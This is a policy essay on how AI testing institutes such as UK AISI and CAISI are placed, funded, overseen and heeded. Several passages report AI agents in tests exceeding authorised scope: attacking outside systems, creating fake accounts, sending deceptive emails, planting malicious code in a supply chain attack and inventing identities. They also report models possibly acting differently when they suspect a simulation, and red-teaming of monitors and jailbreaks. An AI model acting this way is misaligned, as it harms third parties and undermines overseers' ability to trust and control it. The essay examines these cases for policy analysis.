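NASA can keep pilots anonymous because it receives so many reports, generally more than 10,000 a month. Once an analyst has removed the names, a report about a confusing instruction could have come from any of hundreds of crews. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so if UK AISI told a regulator that an unnamed developer's new model could complete a certain kind of attack, the regulator could probably guess which developer it was, especially if only one was about to launch a model. Anonymity would therefore protect almost nobody, and an AI institute would have to rely on legal limits on how the information could be used.

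Another difference from aviation is that a regulator would penalise the AI company, not the engineer who reports a problem. A pilot who reports an error risks her own licence, and immunity removes that risk. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. Immunity for the company might make its managers more willing to let her talk, but she might also need protection from them. On the other hand, an AI company can set a policy on what all its engineers tell testers, which an airline can't easily do with pilots who send their reports to NASA themselves.

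A pilot also gains little by misleading NASA. But an AI company that expects a regulator to see the institute's findings might withhold information, disclose minor flaws to look cooperative, or deliberately report its worst problems to UK AISI so that the regulator could not use them. The FAA faced a small version of this last problem. Bond complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. With so few AI companies, even one that did this could prevent a regulator from using most of what it needed to know about that company's models. A law could reduce this risk, like the limited-use protection proposed in Australia, by letting the regulator act on the same facts if it found them independently.

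The organisations that the NCSC helps are victims of an attack, and they usually want it to stop as much as the NCSC does. A company with a flawed model may want to fix it too, but it also wants to launch before its rivals. Its interests differ most from the testers' in the last few weeks before a release, when it has the least time to fix flaws and the institute most needs to know about them.

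## Whether test findings without legal force change what companies do

An institute that finds a danger in a model still has to persuade the company to act on it. Companies have fixed specific weaknesses that institutes reported. But no institute's finding is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a model's launch, and the companies that held back launches in 2026 seem to have acted on their own assessments.

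### Weaknesses that companies fixed

The most detailed example comes from the US, where CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, in July 2025. The testers found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first they thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself, the attack worked about half the time.

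OpenAI presents this as a case in which outside testers found vulnerabilities and quick feedback helped to resolve them. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so the testing did not stop the flaws from reaching users.

OpenAI also says it tested its safeguards against biological misuse jointly with the institutes, and that the voluntary work made its products more secure. The next day, the AI Security Institute published a post about its collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sides have reason to describe the work favorably, since the institute needs access and the companies want the arrangement to stay voluntary. The story about ChatGPT Agent is more convincing than the general praise because it is specific and somewhat embarrassing to OpenAI. Narayan's claim of "tangible changes" before release included no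 such detail.

Companies also let the UK AI Security Institute test systems that customers never see. In July 2026 the institute described how its staff had been attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models. Companies probably wouldn't allow this if they thought the institute's advice was worthless.

The best statistical evidence comes from UK AISI's trends report of December 2025, in which the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold. The institute made this measurement itself. The rise is what one would expect if companies had acted on the team's reports, but they also had other reasons to improve their safeguards and help from other people.

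OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's launch, shows how much work on safeguards happens outside UK AISI. OpenAI credits new training methods for the model's resistance to jailbreaks. It also used its own automated attackers and hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks. One part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. UK AISI's contribution to the safeguards may be small by comparison, or it may have found the few weaknesses that everyone else missed.

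Skilled testers have still bypassed stronger safeguards. In February 2026, two months after the trends report, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The GPT-6 Astra finding

According to the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in July 2026. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. The agents created fake accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI points out that the institute had given the agents live internet access and switched off the model's cyber filters.

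The institute then built a simulation to test whether models would repeat such behaviour when they could not reach any real systems. In the simulation, an agent had to solve a hard hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its release, the model sometimes carried out a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It also invented identities to deceive the software's developers.

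UK AISI published its full account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

OpenAI knew of the problem by the day of the launch. Its system card, dated 3 September, reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more clearly. The card's log of later changes does not list this finding as an addition. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, also described the result before the institute published its own post. It is not public how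 long before the launch OpenAI heard about the problem. The card's rates probably come from a different version of the test, so they can't be combined with the later ones.

OpenAI launched the model anyway, arguing that Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the company's tests, Sol attacked a planted, off-limits system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol.

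UK AISI's test ranked the two models the other way round. Both results could be right, since a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. OpenAI warns that a clean result in its test does not prove the model will respect every boundary. But the card gives the institute's result for Astra without a figure for Sol, so a reader on launch day would have learned that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that it did so more than four times as often as the model it replaced. It is unclear whether OpenAI had that comparison at the time.

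None of this shows that OpenAI ignored a warning. The institute had switched off filters designed to block this behaviour, and Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might act differently outside one. Nothing public suggests that UK AISI asked for a delay. OpenAI also launched Astra with a new monitor that can pause the model when it seems to exceed its instructions, though the company says the monitor grew out of its own internal use of Astra.

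The timing of the tests is better evidence of the limits of advice. According to the card, UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it had limited time for the tests it did complete. It was still running experiments on the simulation question when the card came out. The institute also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyber tasks, which could hinder efforts to spot misbehaviour from them. The card does not include whether OpenAI fixed this. A body with the power to delay the launch could have insisted on knowing whether the problem was fixed and on having time to finish the tests.

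### Launches that companies held back themselves

In spring 2026 UK AISI tested two models on its 32-step network attack and got similar results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, with an average pass rate of 71.4% against 68.6%. Yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. The institute's hacking scores can't explain the different decisions, which may have reflected different safeguards or other evidence about the risks.

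OpenAI also held back work in 2026 for reasons of its own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it concluded that Astra might reach the company's highest level of hacking capability, tightened its controls, and paused any internal work with Astra-based models that did not comply. In September it shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that protections like those UK AISI had switched off for its test might not be enough for future models. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", attributes it to OpenAI's internal tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The institute's finding may have made OpenAI look harder for the problem, but no public evidence shows that it caused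 the decision.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks because UK AISI reports to companies in private, and a company that delays a launch has little reason to credit a government tester. The institute may have prompted some of the decisions that companies describe as their own.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. On 1 December UK AISI published the new model's results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute had spent five months building. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra, on the market since September, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6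 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the institute's set-up gave both models more access to internal systems than it intended.

OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company did not say that the institute's result had prompted those protections. The finding had a clearer effect on the government. The prime minister saw it before his statement of 30 November, and the National Cyber Security Centre used it to tell businesses that their networks might no longer be safe and that they should take old systems offline.

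### Cheap fixes and expensive delays

Companies that fix flaws but seldom delay launches for an adviser may be following their incentives. Suppose a delay costs a company c, and launching without it carries a probability p of a serious attack that would cost the company h and everyone, including the company, H. The company gains from waiting only if p is greater than c/h, which is higher than the threshold for the public to gain, c/H.

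As an example with invented figures, let the company's loss from waiting (c) be £30 million, its loss if the harm occurs (h) be £500 million, and the total damage to everyone (H) be £5 billion. The company would then wait only if the risk exceeded 6%, while the public would want it to wait at any risk above 0.6%. If the risk is 2%, the company expects to lose £10 million by launching and £30 million by waiting, so it launches, even though the expected damage to everyone is £100 million. The company could make this decision even if it fully accepted the institute's report.

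The company should make a £200,000 software fix once the risk exceeds 0.04%, so nobody has to force it. Advice can work well for flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent and still fail when the remedy is a month's delay. The calculation leaves out what customers lose while they wait, which would raise the public's threshold for a delay. Laws that made companies pay for more of the damage would lower the company's threshold. A company that also disputes the size of the risk is even less likely to accept a delay.

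### One disagreement under four arrangements

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in Britain in three weeks. Testers have the model work unsupervised on a hard hacking task, and it attacks outside systems in 12% of simulated runs. The company replies that the model detected the simulation and that its filters would stop a real attack. The testers want four more weeks to check both claims, which would delay the launch.

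UK AISI ran the test in the first three arrangements in the table. In the last, the company hired a private auditor because a law required it to.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the danger | Who can delay the launch | What appeal exists | Who answers to Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory institute | The company, and ministers if the institute tells them | Only the company | None, because there is no order | The minister, for the institute's work and for the lack of a rule |
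| Institute with powers | The company and the institute's own enforcement staff | The institute | Internal review of the order, then the courts | The institute's head, and the minister if it sits in a department |
| Separate regulator | The company, and the regulator if the institute may pass the finding on | The regulator | The courts for the order, ministers for the limit behind it | The regulator's head for the decision, ministers for the limit |
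| Auditor backed by law | The company, and a public body if the law requires a report | The company, or a public body if the law allows it | A complaint to whoever licenses auditors | The minister, for the law and the licensing but not the auditor's judgement |

If the institute only advises, the company can launch on schedule. UK AISI could ask ministers to press the company, or publish its finding. Publishing would warn possible victims, but the institute might lose access to the next model. Parliament might hear nothing, since a minister asked about the model could decline to comment on individual tests, as Narayan did in January 2026.

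An institute with powers could order the company to wait while its testers finished. The company would object that the same people had designed the test and were enforcing the result, and the mistake in Zero Energy shows that this objection could have some basis. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the order stayed in force during an appeal. If it did, and the court took six weeks to rule, the company would already have served the whole delay. If the court suspended the order, the model would already be on sale by the time it ruled.

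A separate regulator would have to choose between two technical accounts of a test it had not run. It could ask for the test to be repeated with the company's filters switched on, which would answer the company's second claim fairly quickly. The claim about simulation is harder to settle, because nobody can safely test the model against real targets. The regulator would have to decide how much doubt to accept, using a limit that ministers had set before anyone knew which company it would affect.

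The auditor would report first to the company that pays it. If the law required only an audit, the company could read the report, disagree and launch the model anyway. The law would also need to require that serious findings go to a public body with the power to act, and to stop the company from replacing the auditor with a more agreeable one. Otherwise, UK AISI might never hear of the danger, even though its staff could be best able to judge it.

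The three arrangements with legal powers can also make the opposite mistake and delay a safe product. If the company is right about its filters, customers wait an extra week and the company loses sales for nothing. An adviser can't impose that delay, which is the main argument for the advisory arrangement in a case like this.

### Records that would show whether advice is enough

The government could settle much of this by keeping a register of what UK AISI recommends. For each serious finding, the register would list when the company learned of it, the remedy the institute proposed, the company's reply, the result of any retest after the fix, and whether the launch date moved. The government could publish each entry once the company had fixed the flaw, or after a fixed period if it hadn't, and show unpublished entries to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

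The US National Transportation Safety Board also can't enforce its recommendations, but it publishes the replies it receives and marks each one as acceptable or unacceptable.

A simple acceptance rate would mislead people. If companies accepted 36 of 40 recommendations, the rate would be 90%, even if the four they rejected were the only ones that would have delayed a launch. In that case, companies would have rejected the advice every time it was expensive to follow. The register should therefore record how serious each danger was and roughly what the remedy would have cost.

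It would also help to know how quickly companies fix similar flaws that their own staff or private testers report. If they fix those just as fast, the institute may still help by finding new problems, but its official status adds little pressure.

In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. Without a new law, ministers could ask each developer to state publicly which of these it has adopted and why it has rejected the others.

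The most important entries would be those in which a company rejected a serious finding and launched on time. If there were none after two years of regular testing, the case for adding legal powers would be much weaker. If there were several, researchers could check whether the danger the institute described later caused harm, and whether the company had sound reasons for disagreeing.

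## Where an institute can be placed: ministry, standards agency or independent body

UK AISI is part of a government ministry, so a register of its advice would contain only what ministers let it publish. The American institute belongs to a standards agency, and some Asian governments have put theirs in public research bodies. A government could also create an independent body by law, or leave testing to private evaluators and regulate them.

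A government has to grant legal powers over companies separately, whether the institute sits in a ministry, in a standards agency or on its own. The choice mostly determines who appoints the head, who sets the budget and agenda, and whether the institute can publish without permission. It also affects how much the institute can pay its staff, whether they can work with secret information, and how easily the next government can change the institute.

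### The British institute inside a ministry

UK AISI is legally part of the Cabinet Office. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers decide what it works on. Their control extends to its name, which changed in February 2025 from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

Parliament didn't vote on the institute's founding in 2023 or on the changes made to it in 2025. Sunak, who founded it, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). Kyle announced its new name and narrower remit at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He said he had set up a team on criminal misuse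 to work with the Home Office, and had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source.

It is less clear how much the institute's daily work changed. Kyle insisted that it wouldn't, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Both could be right if the institute had never done much on bias. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the technology industry, had a different worry. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* said the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory showed that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI.

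An elected minister can reasonably direct public money towards the dangers they think are most serious. But a later minister could use a speech and a letter in the same way to drop research on loss of control.

The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 was just as easy. The UK government said in its fact sheet that the move was needed to spread AI through the civil service faster, and didn't mention testing. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up the technology department would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus, just after the department had recovered from the disruption of being set up. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs still didn't know where the department's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. Nothing public suggests that the upheaval interrupted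 testing at UK AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's launch in early September.

Being part of a ministry has helped the institute in other ways. In 2025 the government gave it £240 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, enough for about three and a half years at its present rate of spending. Civil service pay is low for this kind of work, but the government has relaxed its pay rules for the institute. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, including a special technical allowance, though many recruits still took a pay cut.

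The institute can also work with secret information, which was one of the UK government's reasons for setting up its own testers. Some of the staff come from intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and the institute helps the security agencies prepare for new threats. A tester checking whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work needs colleagues who know how the agent is made.

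Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check UK AISI. Mint reports that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. It also reports that they privately worry about new AI systems and that many want the government to intervene more. The institute has no legal right to publish, and it released its November 2026 letter because the prime minister asked it to.

### A committee's trouble getting a meeting

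Parliament checks the institute mainly through select committees, the groups of MPs that question ministers and officials. On 7 September 2026, Byrne wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, about the meeting he had requested in July. He said his committee needed the institute's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan, the AI minister.

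UK AISI gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, after MPs had waited about three months, so the pressure may have worked. The delay doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding scrutiny, because Byrne sent his request shortly before the government broke up the institute's department, and his letter gives only his side.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says its formal job is to examine the business department, whereas UK AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. The MPs who have done most to examine the institute therefore have no formal responsibility for scrutinising its ministry. Narayan holds posts in both departments, which helps a little. By convention, civil servants who give evidence to a committee speak for their minister, so MPs who question the institute's director can expect to hear the government's position.

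### The American institute inside a standards agency

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. It belongs to the Department of Commerce but doesn't regulate anyone. One might expect an AI institute there to benefit from NIST's reputation for neutral measurement and to have some protection from politics.

The US AI Safety Institute survived a change of president. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing (NIST, 2025). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group ARI welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. ARI thought the next challenge was to give the center enough resources and authority.

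But the center's priorities did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and the other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. According to its web page, the center also has the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A European regulator would therefore have reason to be careful with the center's safety findings.

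The White House has also had considerable influence over who runs the center. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days, after the White House realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Removing him could count as a precaution against capture, but a political motive is at least as plausible, because the administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic over military uses of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, continued to oversee the center.

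By the time Fall left, the center had largely stopped publishing. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials on 26 June about a reported order for it to stop releasing its test results. His reasons had to do with competition as well as safety. CAISI's reports expose weaknesses in Chinese models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The halt may not have been complete. The center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the center either published it just before the order or had permission to continue with some foreign models.

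By November the center had a new name and no permanent head. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

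CAISI needs more money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which would still be well under half of UK AISI's. Congress has to approve the increase.

Placing the American institute in a standards agency therefore kept it from becoming a regulator but did little to protect it from the White House. Congressman Jay Obernolte wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law, which would make it harder to abolish. But a president could still repeat everything that happened in 2026 unless the law also protected the director and the institute's right to publish.

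### Public research bodies and networks

South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory, so the institute's staff can work as researchers outside the civil service. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to run such an institute, which gives it a firmer legal basis than UK AISI has.

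Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry, and several ministries jointly steer its work. Shared oversight makes it harder for one minister to redirect an institute, but it may also make it harder to reach agreement on anything controversial.

Canada's institute belongs to the industry ministry, but its research is split between two other bodies. The ministry sends government projects to the National Research Council, while the research organisation CIFAR funds projects that academics propose. A minister who lost interest in a danger could stop the government's work on it without necessarily ending the academics' work.

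India's institute is the most dispersed, with a network of universities and research bodies around a small government hub. A network can draw on experts who would never join a ministry, and removing any one member would not silence it. But it would struggle to test an unreleased frontier model, because a company worried about theft will not want to send the model to a dozen universities.

### What an arm's-length body would protect

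Britain has three main kinds of arm's-length body, and they protect an institute to very different degrees.

An executive agency has its own chief executive and accounts but remains legally part of a ministry. Ministers can create or close one without a new law. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced that he was abolishing Public Health England, an executive agency. Turning UK AISI into an executive agency would give it a clearer management structure but hardly any protection from ministers.

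A non-departmental public body is further from ministers. It usually has its own legal identity and a board, and most of its staff are not civil servants. Ministers still tend to appoint the chair and set the budget, but the board runs the organisation. One example is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. Under the 2022 act that created it, ministers cannot dissolve ARIA for ten years, though they can give it directions on national security grounds.

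The last kind is a non-ministerial department, which has civil servants but no minister in charge. The Food Standards Agency is a good precedent for AI because it took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which also promoted British farming. The crisis over mad cow disease had destroyed public confidence in that arrangement. The new agency, set up in 2000, got its own board and a legal right to publish its advice to ministers. UK AISI has no such right, and its parent ministry also promotes the use of AI.

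Even an act of parliament gives a body limited protection from ministers. In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the health department. Ministers can also leave a body's legal duties unchanged but cut its budget until it can't carry them out.

Arm's-length status also does little to protect a body from company influence. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what stopped commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. ARIA's distance from ministers may even have made the problem harder to deal with, since a ministry official who took such a job would have to answer to a superior.

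Kyle's abandoned 2024 plan would have made UK AISI an arm's-length body. The institute could probably still have done secret work. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, has been a non-departmental public body since 2021, and the defence laboratory that already works with UK AISI is an executive agency. Both kinds of body can employ people with security clearance and keep secrets on secure computers.

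An independent institute would be more likely to lose some of its influence with ministers, who lobbied Washington when American developers were reportedly holding models back. They might have lobbied as hard for an independent body, but officials inside a ministry can get a minister's attention more easily. Ministers could also ignore an independent body's unwelcome advice more easily by presenting it as the view of an outside organisation.

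Making UK AISI a non-departmental public body would probably improve pay, but less than the institute's supporters might hope. Such bodies can usually set their own pay scales, though the Treasury has to approve the highest salaries. UK AISI's technical allowance has already closed part of the pay gap without a change in legal form.

### Private evaluators and who pays them

Testing by private evaluators would make testers most independent of ministers, and it fits what the companies have offered. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host external evaluators within the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that include audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls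 for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Under these pledges, companies can limit what the evaluators see or do without them altogether, as the Associated Press points out. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to another Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. By November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the news agency that the role of government testers becomes unclear if companies set up or hire their own evaluators.

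California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they use outside assessors, and to state how far those assessors took part in assessing each new frontier model. It doesn't require outside testing, so a developer that used no assessors can say so and still comply. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

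Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if the companies they evaluate choose and pay them. Suppose an evaluation firm has five clients that each pay it the same amount. If a harsh report loses it one client, its income falls by a fifth. A lenient report loses it nothing unless something goes wrong and someone traces the fault back to the audit. UK AISI's budget doesn't fall when a company dislikes its findings, though the company may refuse to let it test the next model.

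There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors affects how accurately they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had always hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

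The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. AI audits would also be harder to check, because repeating a test on an unreleased model requires the company's cooperation, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. Still, a government could copy most of the scheme by charging developers a levy, assigning evaluators itself and asking UK AISI to repeat a sample of their tests.

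Some private evaluators already avoid taking payment from AI companies. METR, the nonprofit whose employee described "soft pressure" from companies, has relied mainly on donations and has said it doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations. However, it has accepted free use of their models, and it still needs the companies to give it access.

Private firms can't easily handle government secrets. A ministry could give some of their staff security clearances, but it might not want a company that also works for AI developers to know exactly which details of a biological weapon it is trying to keep secret.

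### Who oversees the tester?

An institute that runs dangerous tests can cause harm itself. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how, in 2026, AI agents in UK AISI's own tests attempted cyber attacks and created false identities without being told to. The public learned of this because the institute chose to publish it.

Nobody outside the government has the specific job of investigating such an incident. The National Audit Office can examine how the institute spends its money, and the data protection regulator can act if a test exposes personal information. MPs can ask questions but can't easily check the answers, particularly if a test involved secret material. The Commons committee's call for mandatory incident reporting mainly concerns developers. A bill could extend the duty to anyone who tests a frontier model, including the state.

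An AI regulator could oversee a government testing institute in the way the Health and Safety Executive oversees biological laboratories. The Executive inspects government laboratories that handle dangerous germs as well as private ones, but it can't prosecute a ministry, because British health and safety law exempts the Crown, which includes government departments, from prosecution. A future AI regulator with the same limits could publicly censure UK AISI but not fine it. A tester that was legally separate from the Crown could face the same penalties as a company.

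The institute's own staff are the most likely to notice a careless test. As civil servants, they can take some concerns to the independent Civil Service Commission, which protects them better than a contract with a private evaluator might. But the Commission can hear only complaints about breaches of the civil service code, and a tester who thinks an experiment is technically reckless may not be able to show a breach. Parliament could have its Intelligence and Security Committee oversee secret work, since its members can see classified material and already oversee the intelligence agencies.

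### Which form protects which kind of independence?

The table compares the main forms an institute can take. The column on a statutory body describes what a British government could set up, and the details would depend on the act that created it.

| | Ministry (UK AISI) | Standards agency (CAISI) | Statutory body | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The department | The administration | Usually ministers for the chair and the board for the chief executive | Its own board or owners |
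| Who sets the budget and agenda | Ministers | Congress sets the budget, the administration most of the agenda | Ministers set the budget, the board most of the agenda | Clients, donors and any audit law |
| Who decides on publication | Ministers | The administration | The body itself, if the act says so | Depends on the contract with the company |
| Pay | Civil service salary plus an allowance | Federal pay limits | Own scale, with Treasury limits at the top | Market rates |
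| Secret information | Yes | Yes, with security agencies | Yes, with clearance | Only if the government allows it |
| What a new government needs to change it | An announcement | An order from the administration | A new law, or a budget cut | A change to the audit rules |

An institute is best protected from ministers as a statutory body, especially if its act includes a right to publish and limits on removing its head. Those two provisions would have made the most difference to CAISI in 2026. They would constrain ministers little while the institute's advice suits them, so the best time to pass them is probably before a serious disagreement.

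A publicly funded institute does not depend on AI companies for its income, whether it sits in a ministry, a standards agency or a statutory body. Private evaluators do, unless someone other than the developer pays them. But public bodies recruit from the same few companies, and a rule against hiring anyone who recently worked at a developer would exclude many of the best candidates. Declarations of interest, limits on shareholdings and a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested would do more to limit these conflicts of interest than changing the institute's legal form.

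How separate an institute is from regulators depends mostly on the law that governs information sharing. NIST has never been a regulator, but being a standards agency doesn't prevent it from sending a test result to one. The act that establishes a statutory body could ban it from doing so.

No institutional form would have protected UK AISI from the reported White House request in September 2026. An independent British body would have needed access to the same American models and might have had less help from ministers in regaining it. A government that wanted to keep this advantage could leave the institute in the Cabinet Office and pass a short act to protect its remit and its right to publish. Ministers would still appoint its leaders and set its budget, but they could no longer drop part of its work or hold back a warning without breaking the law.
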